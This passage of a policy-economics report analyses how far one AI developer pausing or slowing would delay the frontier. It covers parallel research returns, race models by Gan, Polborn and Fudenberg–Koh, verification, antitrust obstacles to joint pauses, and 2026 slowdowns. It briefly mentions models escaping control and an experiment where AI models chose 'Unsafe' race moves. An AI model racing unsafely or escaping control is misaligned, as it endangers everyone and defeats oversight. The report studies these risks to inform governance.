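| Developers | Expected wait, own resources (months) | Added wait, own resources | Added wait, fixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
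| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Stopping one of four developers makes the wait a third longer under either assumption. The delay in months differs because the wait is shorter to begin with when added developers bring their own resources. If new companies attract new money and chips, the pace effect therefore shrinks much faster as the industry grows from two developers to eight, from 30 months to about one, compared with 20 months to about three in a fixed pool.

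Loury's own result falls between these assumptions. In his model, firms choose how much to spend, and each spends less as the number of rivals grows. But the cuts are too small to offset the extra firms, so the first success still comes sooner on average. Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* describes a case closer to the fixed pool, in which adding firms does not change the amount of innovation.

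The fixed-pool figures also assume that the stopped developer's chips and staff sit idle. If its rivals took over all of them and used them equally well, there would be no delay.

Most slowdowns are temporary, and a pause delays the frontier much less than stopping for good. If no rival has succeeded by the time the developer returns, the search continues as if the pause had never happened. The expected delay is therefore the added wait from the table multiplied by the chance that a rival succeeds during the pause. With four developers and a six-month pause, that chance is 26% and the added wait is five months, so the expected delay is 1.3 months. For short pauses, the expected delay is roughly the length of the pause divided by the number of developers. A complete six-week pause by one of four developers would delay the milestone by about ten days on average.

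### A leader with a lead

Under independent search, no developer can have a lead, because none is ever closer to the goal than another. Suppose instead that all developers follow the same path at the same speed, and that the leader is *g* months ahead of the runner-up. If the leader pauses for *L* months, this delays the frontier by *g* or *L* months, whichever is smaller.

If the leader is two months ahead and pauses for six months, it delays the frontier by two months. The frontier stands still for those two months while the runner-up catches up. The runner-up then advances it at the usual speed, reaching each point two months later than the leader would have. Pausing for a year would not delay the frontier any further. If a follower pauses, the frontier is not delayed, because the follower was not going to reach anything first.

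In this model, the number of developers matters only because it affects the lead. A newcomer that arrives a week behind the leader reduces the largest possible delay to a week.

The result changes if the runner-up has been learning from the leader. Suppose it moves at full speed while it is behind, but at only 60% of that speed once nobody is ahead. It still draws level after two months. In the remaining four months of the pause it makes only 2.4 months' worth of progress, whereas the leader would have been six months further on. The frontier is therefore 3.6 months late when the pause ends. In general, if the runner-up moves at a fraction *v* of full speed once it is in front and the pause is longer than the lead,

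delay at the end of the pause = *g* + (1 − *v*) × (*L* − *g*).

If the runner-up needs no help from the leader, *v* is 1 and the delay equals the lead. If it cannot make any progress without that help, *v* is 0 and the delay equals the whole pause. *v* should be higher when there are several close rivals, because they can still copy one another.

### Pooled research

A third possibility is that every useful finding soon reaches every developer, so the whole industry works like one large research team. The pace of progress then depends on total research input:

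pace = constant × (total input)^*λ*.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how well research divides among people and machines working at the same time. If *λ* is 1, doubling the input doubles the pace. If it is 0.5, the industry needs four times the input to double the pace.

Losing a developer with 25% of the total input cuts the pace by 25% if *λ* is 1. If *λ* is 0.5, the pace falls by only 13%, because the square root of 0.75 is 0.87. A six-month pause by that developer would delay the frontier by 1.5 months if *λ* is 1 and by 0.8 months if *λ* is 0.5.

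Here the size of the slowed developer matters more than its rank. With *λ* at 0.5, losing a company with 40% of the input would cut the pace by 23%, and losing one with 5% would cut it by 2.5%, regardless of which had the best model. If the leader were a smaller company that had made good use of other people's ideas, stopping it would delay the industry less than stopping a larger follower.

### Which model fits which kind of progress

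Independent search best describes a breakthrough that nobody yet knows how to make, such as a new way of training models, especially if companies keep their failures secret. It fits less well when all the companies are trying the same idea, because an idea that fails for one will probably fail for the others. Additional companies then protect less against delay than the formula implies.

The model with a leader suits progress along a known path. If everyone expects a larger training run to produce a better AI system, progress depends mainly on who first has the chips, data and working code. The model with pooled research suits the many small improvements to algorithms that spread through papers, open models and staff changing companies.

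The next table shows how many months the frontier is delayed when one developer pauses for six months. In the rows other than the leader's, all developers are equal in size. The figures for independent search use an *h* of 1/60. For the leader, the table uses the average lead when the developers' arrival dates fall at random within a year, and leaves out spillovers.

| Model | 2 developers | 4 developers | 8 developers |
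|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Leader pauses | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Pooled research, *λ* = 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Pooled research, *λ* = 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Going from two developers to eight reduces the delay to between a fifth and a third of what it was, depending on the model. With eight developers, a six-month pause delays the frontier by about 12 to 40 days.

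A single slowdown can affect all three kinds of progress at once. For example, a company that stops its large training runs but continues its small experiments falls behind on the known path while still contributing to the search for new methods.

### What researchers know about diminishing returns

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why each extra researcher adds less than the last: researchers may duplicate each other's work, and they may struggle to divide up the most valuable research. Both imply that *λ* is below 1, but there is little evidence on how far below.

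Forecasters mostly choose a value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, following earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses 0.6, though its researchers say they know of no good evidence for it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes 0.5 for the effect of research compute. If a developer with a quarter of the input stopped, these values imply that the industry's pace would fall by 19%, 16% or 13%, respectively.

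Published estimates of *λ* for research in general are much lower. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many of them and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. At that value, the same developer's departure would cut the pace by only 6%. But a thousand researchers would also make progress only four times as fast as one, which is hard to believe of an AI company. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research input by labour, so the average depends partly on the choice of measure.

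The history of AI progress does not reveal *λ* either. The usual formula, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) set out in *Estimating Idea Production*, is

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *I* is research input and *θ* (theta) is a constant. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When technology and input both grow steadily, dividing one growth rate by the other gives the ratio *λ*/*β*, but not *λ* itself.

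In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate this ratio at about 1 for AI, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. A ratio of 1 is consistent with *λ* and *β* both being 1, in which case losing a quarter of the input slows progress by a quarter, but it is equally consistent with both being 0.2. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, which also don't determine *λ* and *β* individually.

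Research input is also hard to define. For a chess program, it could be the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues found that researchers often cannot rule out a *λ* of zero, which would mean that effort makes no difference. This uncertainty is mostly due to the limits of the data.

Some slowdowns remove only part of a developer's input. A company that reassigns its researchers but keeps its chips running experiments loses labour but not compute. Forethought attributes half of software progress to labour, so its exponent for labour alone is 0.3, and losing a quarter of the industry's researchers would cut the pace by about 8%. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute for experiments as the only input that matters, partly to keep the model simple, so moving staff would make no difference in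 its model.

AI researchers seem to lean towards compute as the most important input to AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which researchers estimated how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. On average, they thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it least. Their answers varied widely, and some may have misunderstood the question.

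### Experiments with teams of AI agents

The economist Phil Trammell proposes a more direct test in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Larger and larger groups of AI agents would work on the same research problem for the same length of time, and researchers would measure how much more the larger groups achieve. This would separate the effect of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A few recent experiments come close to this test.

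In *Agensh* (2026), teams of agents tried to rebuild existing software. On pandoc, a document converter, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while eight agents took until the check at an hour and a half. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which corresponds to a *λ* of roughly 0.4. This is a crude estimate from one task with widely spaced checks, and rebuilding a known program is probably easier to divide up than finding a new idea.

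Running agents in parallel helps less on tasks closer to AI research. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents improved results on three of four tasks, by 21% in one case, but did not help improve the training of a small language model. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated "laboratories" working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8% accuracy on their test problem, while a single laboratory reached 78.2% with 40 papers. The three were faster, but they sometimes ran similar experiments without having each other's results.

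By contrast, *ENPIRE* (2026) found that adding more physical robots, each controlled by its own agent, drastically shortened the search for a training method that worked. Robots cannot run an experiment faster than real time, so testing several ideas at once saves a lot of time. Large training runs are also slow, so a developer that can afford to try a different one may add more to the industry's pace than expected from its share of the researchers.

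These agents all worked for the same team, whereas AI companies compete. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their results and took on specialised roles produced code that ran between 2% and 28% faster than code from agents exploring independently. Competitors that keep secrets lose some of these gains and probably duplicate more work, so losing one of them should matter less. But Trammell points out that copies of one AI model tend to share biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. A company with different models and research tastes may find things its rivals would miss. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

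The value of *λ* may also fall as the industry grows. Trammell argues that some steps must be done in sequence, however many researchers there are. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula relating performance to the logarithm of the number of agents, so each added agent helps less than the one before, but the researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns before fitting it. If returns fall this way, losing a developer delays the frontier less in a large industry than in a small one, even if the developer's share of the input is the same.

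Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could help by publishing how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI models that do research. Companies could also randomly give similar teams different amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff and compute. The managers' answers would be close to an estimate of *λ* inside one company.

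*λ* matters less for a long slowdown than for a short one. Suppose a developer with a quarter of the industry's research input stops for good, while everyone else's input continues to triple each year. The remaining developers take 3.1 months to reach the input the whole industry had when that developer stopped, and from then on their input stays 3.1 months behind what the industry's would have been. In the pooled model, software progress can never fall more than 3.1 months behind, whatever the value of *λ*. If one of two equal developers stops, the limit is 7.6 months, and if one of eight stops, it is 1.5 months.

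### Whether a paused developer catches up

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether a developer that pauses larger training runs and later resumes them continues from where it stopped or jumps to where it would have been without the pause. The answer matters most for the model with a leader. AI Impacts thinks it is somewhere between the two, but does not know where.

How the leader resumes work can change the delay a great deal. If a leader with a two-month lead pauses for six months, and the runner-up slows to 60% speed once in front, the frontier is 3.6 months late when the leader returns. If the leader then jumps back to its old trend, the delay disappears, and only the capabilities due during the pause arrive late. If it first adopts what the runner-up has discovered and then moves at full speed, the delay stays at 3.6 months. If it restarts from its old position and learns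 nothing from its rival, it takes another six months to regain the lead, and by then the frontier is six months late.

How much a company gives up by pausing also depends on whether it jumps back to the trend afterward. If it does, it regains its lead, but if it continues from where it stopped, it loses six months of that lead.

One way to estimate how quickly a paused company could catch up is to ask how good a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, progress comes mostly from compute, and a paused company with enough chips can catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, the methods developed since then were essential, and a company that stopped developing methods has to learn or invent the ones it missed. AI Impacts expects a very large training run to go better if the company did one a tenth of the size a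 year earlier. A paused company misses that practice, and may also lose revenue, investors and staff.

Gan's model gives an intermediate answer, because the developer's stock of chips doubles every six months whether or not it is doing research. Without a pause, the developer takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan's equations imply that a six-month pause at the start of this period would delay the second milestone by only 2.4 months, because the developer would resume research with twice as many chips. The same pause after the first year would delay it by 4.4 months, because by then each month of research produces more progress.

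A partial slowdown also delays the frontier less than one might expect. Gan calculates that halving research's share of compute for the whole period would extend it from 18 months to 22.1. If the stock of chips never grew, the same cut would extend an 18-month period to more than 25 months. All these results depend on the company being able to keep buying chips while it holds back.

A paused developer catches up only to the extent that resources it can use, such as its stock of chips or its rivals' published methods, keep growing during the pause. Its own models do not improve while it waits, and research increasingly depends on them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. At 15% per point, AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. As the industry approaches that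 level, a paused developer loses more by relying on its old models and can expect to recover less of the lost time.

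## How rivals react, and how their number changes the reaction

When one developer slows down, its rivals may speed up and cancel the delay to the frontier, or ease off and add to it. Economists who model AI races find that the reaction depends partly on how many rivals there are, but they disagree about the direction.

### A race for a prize

In November 2026 Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a race among equal developers that starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists. Each developer has its own computing power and decides at the start what share of it to use for capability research. Safety research always takes 5%, and the rest serves customers. A developer that uses half its computing power for capability research needs 18 months to finish.

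Speed is dangerous in this model because a developer that hurries has learned less about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, each developer keeps a valuable business, and one also wins a prize that represents commercial leadership. Finishing early improves the odds of winning the prize. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together.

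A developer will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger to make up for what it costs. Gan calls the required amount the hurdle:

hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *N* is the number of developers.
- *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, 0.25% in the baseline.
- *κ* (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. At the baseline value of 0.075, each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08.
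- *π* (pi, here not the number 3.14) is the prize as a share of everything the developers could gain. It equals the prize divided by the sum of the prize and the value of all *N* businesses.

Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole race. A hurdle of 1% means another month of delay must lower this total by 0.01.

The hurdle rises with the number of developers for two reasons. A developer that delays alone removes only 1/*N* of the danger that all of them would remove by delaying together, so the delay has to be worth more before the developer will accept it. A head start could also win the developer the prize from its *N* − 1 rivals, and there are more of them as *N* grows. The prize share *π* falls as developers join, because the total includes more businesses, but it does not fall enough to stop the hurdle from rising.

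With three developers and a prize worth three times one developer's business, *π* is 0.5 and the hurdle is 8.3%. Under a common rule that served the developers' joint interest, the hurdle would be only *r*, or 0.25%, because nobody gains a head start when all slow down together and the rule accounts for the whole danger.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
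|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Four developers already spend the maximum 95% on capability research, since safety takes the other 5%. A fifth developer therefore does not change the speed of the race.

### When one of three developers holds back

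Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three developers almost stops, by cutting its research share to the 0.06% that a common rule would set. The other two also cut their shares, from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the developer instead cuts its share to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the risk falls to 68%.

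Most of that improvement happened because one developer nearly stopped adding to the risk. If the other two had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. The remaining 4 of the 18 percentage points came from the rivals' restraint.

The reaction matters more for the pace effect. Since the three developers start level, a slowdown by one would not delay the frontier at all if the others kept to their plans. But when one nearly stops, the other two ease off and spend 35% of their compute on research. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, they then finish after about 20 months instead of 18, which delays the frontier by about two months.

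The other two developers ease off because each now has more to lose in a catastrophe. With the third almost out of the race, each one's chance of winning the prize has risen from one in three to nearly one in two.

A smaller slowdown can have the opposite effect. Gan shows that rivals respond to a slight restraint by slowing down only if

prize ÷ value of one developer's business > *N*(*N* − 2).

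When one developer is slowed, its rivals speed up if the prize is worth less than a certain multiple of an ordinary developer's business, and slow down if it is worth more. That multiple is 0 with two developers, 3 with three, 8 with four and 48 with eight. A lone rival therefore always slows down a little, whereas seven rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than 48 times an ordinary developer's business.

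A head start is worth most when a developer's chance of winning is close to even. With two developers, the chances start out even, so when one slows down, the race becomes lopsided and the other gains less by hurrying. With eight, each developer starts with about a one-in-eight chance. If one slows down, the chances of the other seven move closer to even, so each month of head start improves them by more than before. The seven also have more to lose in a catastrophe, but this outweighs the temptation to hurry only if the prize is enormous.

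In the baseline the ratio is 3, which is exactly the threshold for three developers, so a slight restraint by one has no effect on the other two. With four or more developers, the others would want to speed up, but they are already at their limit of 95%. Real companies need income from customers and would stay well below that limit, so they would have room to speed up.

### How much depends on the assumptions

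These percentages are not estimates of what real companies would do. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose *κ* so that three developers would spend 50% of their compute on research. They would spend 8% if a head start mattered half as much, and 95% if it mattered twice as much. The rise from 11% to 50% to 95% is therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

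The developers in the model also choose one research share and keep it throughout, so they can't raise it near the end or wait a month to see whether a rival's slowdown is real before responding. Income from customers gives them no reason to hold compute back from research. Gan reports the effects of a large lone slowdown only for three developers, so the 27% could be quite different with eight.

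The effect of the number of developers depends most on the assumption about how their danger adds up. In the baseline, each developer carries one *N*th of the industry's danger, so at a given speed eight developers together are no more dangerous than two. This is hard to believe for training accidents or models that escape control, because adding another developer does not make anyone else's training run safer.

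Gan therefore also tries a version in which each developer brings a fixed danger of its own. The hurdle peaks at 8.3% with three developers. By the same formula, it falls to 8.0% with four and 6.1% with eight, so each developer may race less hard as others join. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers, because more of them are running a risk.

An earlier model, in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), gives a similar result. Several players each decide how tightly to restrain a risky technology. Looser restraint makes a player's technology stronger but may push it past an unknown point at which disaster strikes everyone. The loosest player alone determines the risk, so any stricter player loses ground without making anyone safer, and they all end up equally loose. Polborn finds that the danger comes from having a competitor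 at all, and that further competitors reduce recklessness. Two players is the most dangerous number, at least when players value the prize much less than they fear the disaster.

The two economists disagree less than it seems, because their models use the same expression for the benefit of getting ahead. Among *N* equal competitors, a small step ahead raises one competitor's chance of winning in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*². This is 0.25 with two competitors and 0.11 with eight, so a step ahead is less rewarding when there are more rivals. In Polborn's model, the step adds as much danger with seven rivals as with one, so the temptation to take it weakens. In Gan's baseline, the temptation grows, because the developer's share of the danger falls from a half to an eighth, which is proportionally more than the reward falls.

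Whether developers race harder in a crowded field thus depends on whether each newcomer adds danger or only divides the existing danger among more developers. For loss of control, newcomers seem to add danger, which favours the view that developers do not race much harder in a crowded field than in a field of three. But in Polborn's model, competitors settle at a level that depends only on the most reckless of them, and a larger industry is more likely to include someone very reckless.

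### When developers divide a fixed pool

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms share a fixed pool of chips and staff. Each firm divides its share between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). As more firms enter, each puts a larger part of its share into speed. This makes the industry as a whole faster and the eventual AGI more dangerous, even though total resources are unchanged.

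When developers share a fixed pool of resources and react to one another, extra rivals bring the first success sooner, because firms move chips and people out of safety work. Without those reactions, the number of developers would not affect the timing. By the same reasoning, if a firm leaves and the remaining firms take over its resources, they should spend more of the pool on safety, and AGI should arrive later.

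Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. All the firms keep racing even then. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. An executive who warns that the technology could be disastrous and builds it anyway could therefore be acting consistently.

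Giving every firm more chips always brings AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. With few firms, extra chips can make AGI safer because each firm has more to devote to safety, but above the critical number they make it more dangerous. A limit on compute that improves safety in an industry with many developers could therefore reduce it in one with two or three.

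This research team is fairly hopeful about one company slowing alone. According to UChicago Harris, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may be better off. Gan's threshold suggests that this is more likely to work with two developers than with eight. Whether the commitment is convincing also matters, because a rival that expects the company to return to full speed within weeks has little reason to change a year-long research plan.

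The speed at which ideas spread also matters. Gan considers an extreme case in which every developer publishes its capability findings at once. No developer can then get ahead, so there is no reward for hurrying, and each one's research adds to a danger they all share. They therefore slow to the pace a common rule would set, however many developers there are. Real companies are far from this case, but it suggests that the spread of ideas, which helps rivals replace a slowed developer, also weakens their reason for racing.

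### How people and AI agents play the race

Company leaders may copy a rival or panic when they fall behind, instead of calculating their response as they would in theory. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and analysed the decisions of 338 of them.

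Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step and Unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points each round, 2 or 2.4 compared with 0.6 or 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. This chance could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

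The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and a separate test of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The more interesting results come from analyses that the researchers chose afterwards. Participants copied each other: the odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Being ahead also seemed to matter. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. But this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it did not hold for participants who had just played Unsafe themselves. The evidence that people copy their rivals is therefore much stronger than the evidence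 that falling behind makes them take more risks.

If companies behave like the players in the experiment, a leader that slows down should calm a single rival in two ways, by setting an example and by letting the rival catch up. Both effects should be weaker with many rivals. If the leader slows down, a company in fifth place is still behind three others and can copy any of them instead. The experiment cannot confirm this because each race had only two players.

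Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same kind of race with AI models as the players and varied their number from two to five. The share of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as players joined, and the pattern differed from model to model. Without any instructions about its character, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%, so its position made almost no difference. When told to act as a bold risk-taker, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often in the lead than in last place.

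The models probably did not always understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The study is a reason to doubt any simple law about group size, but it provides very little evidence about how the heads of AI companies would react.

### Slowing down as an invitation

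A slowdown can also change what rivals expect of one another. If several developers would each slow down provided the others did, one of them might persuade the rest by going first. Some leaders describe their own position this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the same but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

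Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment and can pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what that knowledge can handle. Once the firm exceeds that limit, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it generally becomes more likely the further the firm goes past the limit.

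If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is large, both pace themselves. The leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up, while a firm that is behind races until it draws level and then holds back as well. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. An invitation to slow down could work in this middle range, because a visible slowdown might move both firms from racing to pacing. A follower that rushes to close the gap has not necessarily refused the invitation, since it may hold back once it draws level.

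Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide a new capability until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The longer the delay before deployment, the more tempting this becomes.

That model has only two firms, but part of *Racing to Ruin* applies to any number. In that part, firms that stop cannot restart, and the danger depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. Fudenberg and Koh show that if every firm sees immediately when another stops, the race ends at a definite point. The last firm still racing prefers to stop because nobody is chasing it. The second-to-last firm knows that the last will see it stop and then stop too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first firm to stop. With perfect information, this reasoning holds for eight firms as well as for two.

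Two rival firms have less reason to stop if each is slow to learn what the other has done. The first to stop falls behind while its rival continues unaware, and the danger keeps growing. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. If it is somewhat shorter, they do stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Distrust has a similar effect, because neither firm stops if each thinks it likely enough that the other never will.

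Fudenberg and Koh work out the effects of slow news and distrust only for two firms, but both problems should get worse with more firms. Each firm in the chain has to notice that the firms before it have stopped and trust that all the firms after it will stop too. The danger depends on the most advanced firm, so it keeps growing if even one firm never stops.

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition to the US government was a more cautious invitation, because nobody had to slow down first. Employees published it on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide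 progress".

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, rather than pause now. The petition is therefore weak evidence that any company would follow another's lead. It is better evidence that senior people at rival companies agree on what stops them from pausing, which is useful to a company deciding whether going first is futile.

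A more demanding appeal had failed in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all laboratories to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow.

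### Checking more parties

Anthropic's offer to join a pause depends on verification, which gets harder with every added developer. If each developer inspected all the others, two developers would need two inspections and eight would need 56. A shared inspector could reduce the 56 inspections to eight, but would still have to catch every developer that cheated. If each developer had a 5% chance of cheating unnoticed, the chance that at least one did would be about 10% with two developers and 34% with eight.

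Developers are also tempted to cheat under a common rule. When all of them slow down equally, their relative positions stay the same, so one that secretly speeds up gains as much of a head start as it would without the rule. Gan points out that a voluntary promise to keep to the common pace would fail because each developer would do better by breaking it.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord covers five of the seven developers that were within about six months of the frontier late that year, leaving out Amazon and the Chinese company Moonshot. It has no penalties and does not limit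 how fast companies can develop AI. In Gan's model it therefore does not slow the race, though the audits could make the race somewhat safer.

### The antitrust problem

An agreement that did limit speed might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

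The legal risk depends on how the companies coordinate. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers look for dangerous capabilities in new models. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement. It is much higher if the companies sign a formal pact. Having each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor carries a risk between the two.

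A lasting pause needs firm commitments, notices to the other companies, inspections and penalties, all of which help a prosecutor prove that an agreement exists. Even if a court agreed to weigh benefits against harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." A court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

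A larger number of developers makes this problem worse. If only two are close to the frontier, one can slow down in public and wait to see whether the other follows, without talking to it. Eight companies would find this much harder, because each would have to watch seven others and guess at their intentions. They would need written terms and inspections, which create the legal risk. Two of the eight could make a smaller pact, and a court might treat it more leniently because customers could turn to the other six, but those six would also keep advancing the frontier.

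Regulators could remove some of the uncertainty. Until 2024, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines accepting that competitors sometimes need to work together, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents have asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. In new guidelines, the agencies could explain when a court should weigh the merits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically, though the guidelines would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

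A law would solve more of the problem. If Congress required developers to stop at a specified level of dangerous capability, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. A law would also suit an industry with many developers, because they would not have to negotiate with one another and newcomers would face the same limit. Inspectors would still have more companies to check, and Moonshot and the other Chinese developers would slow down only if their government adopted a similar rule.

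## What happened when single developers slowed in 2026

Economists' models predict different reactions to a slowdown, and these predictions can be compared with what happened in 2026. Anthropic kept its best model from the public in April, the US government took two Anthropic models off the market in June, and OpenAI stopped part of its training in late July. Only OpenAI's pause mainly slowed research. The other two events restricted access to models, although Anthropic also slowed some of its research that spring for other reasons.

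| Dates in 2026 | What the company held back | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 9 June | Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Release hold |
| About a month from April | Changes to Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks | Partial slowdown |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed release hold |
| 26 June to about 10 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Release hold at the government's request |
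| Two weeks from late July | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Slowdown |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Slowdown |
| Several weeks around August | Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Partial slowdown |
| Late September to 23 October | OpenAI's frontier training and internal use of its best models | Slowdown |

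### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but offered it only to a closed network of partners, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The company withheld models of this class from the public for nine weeks, until it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 had safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5, which lacked them.

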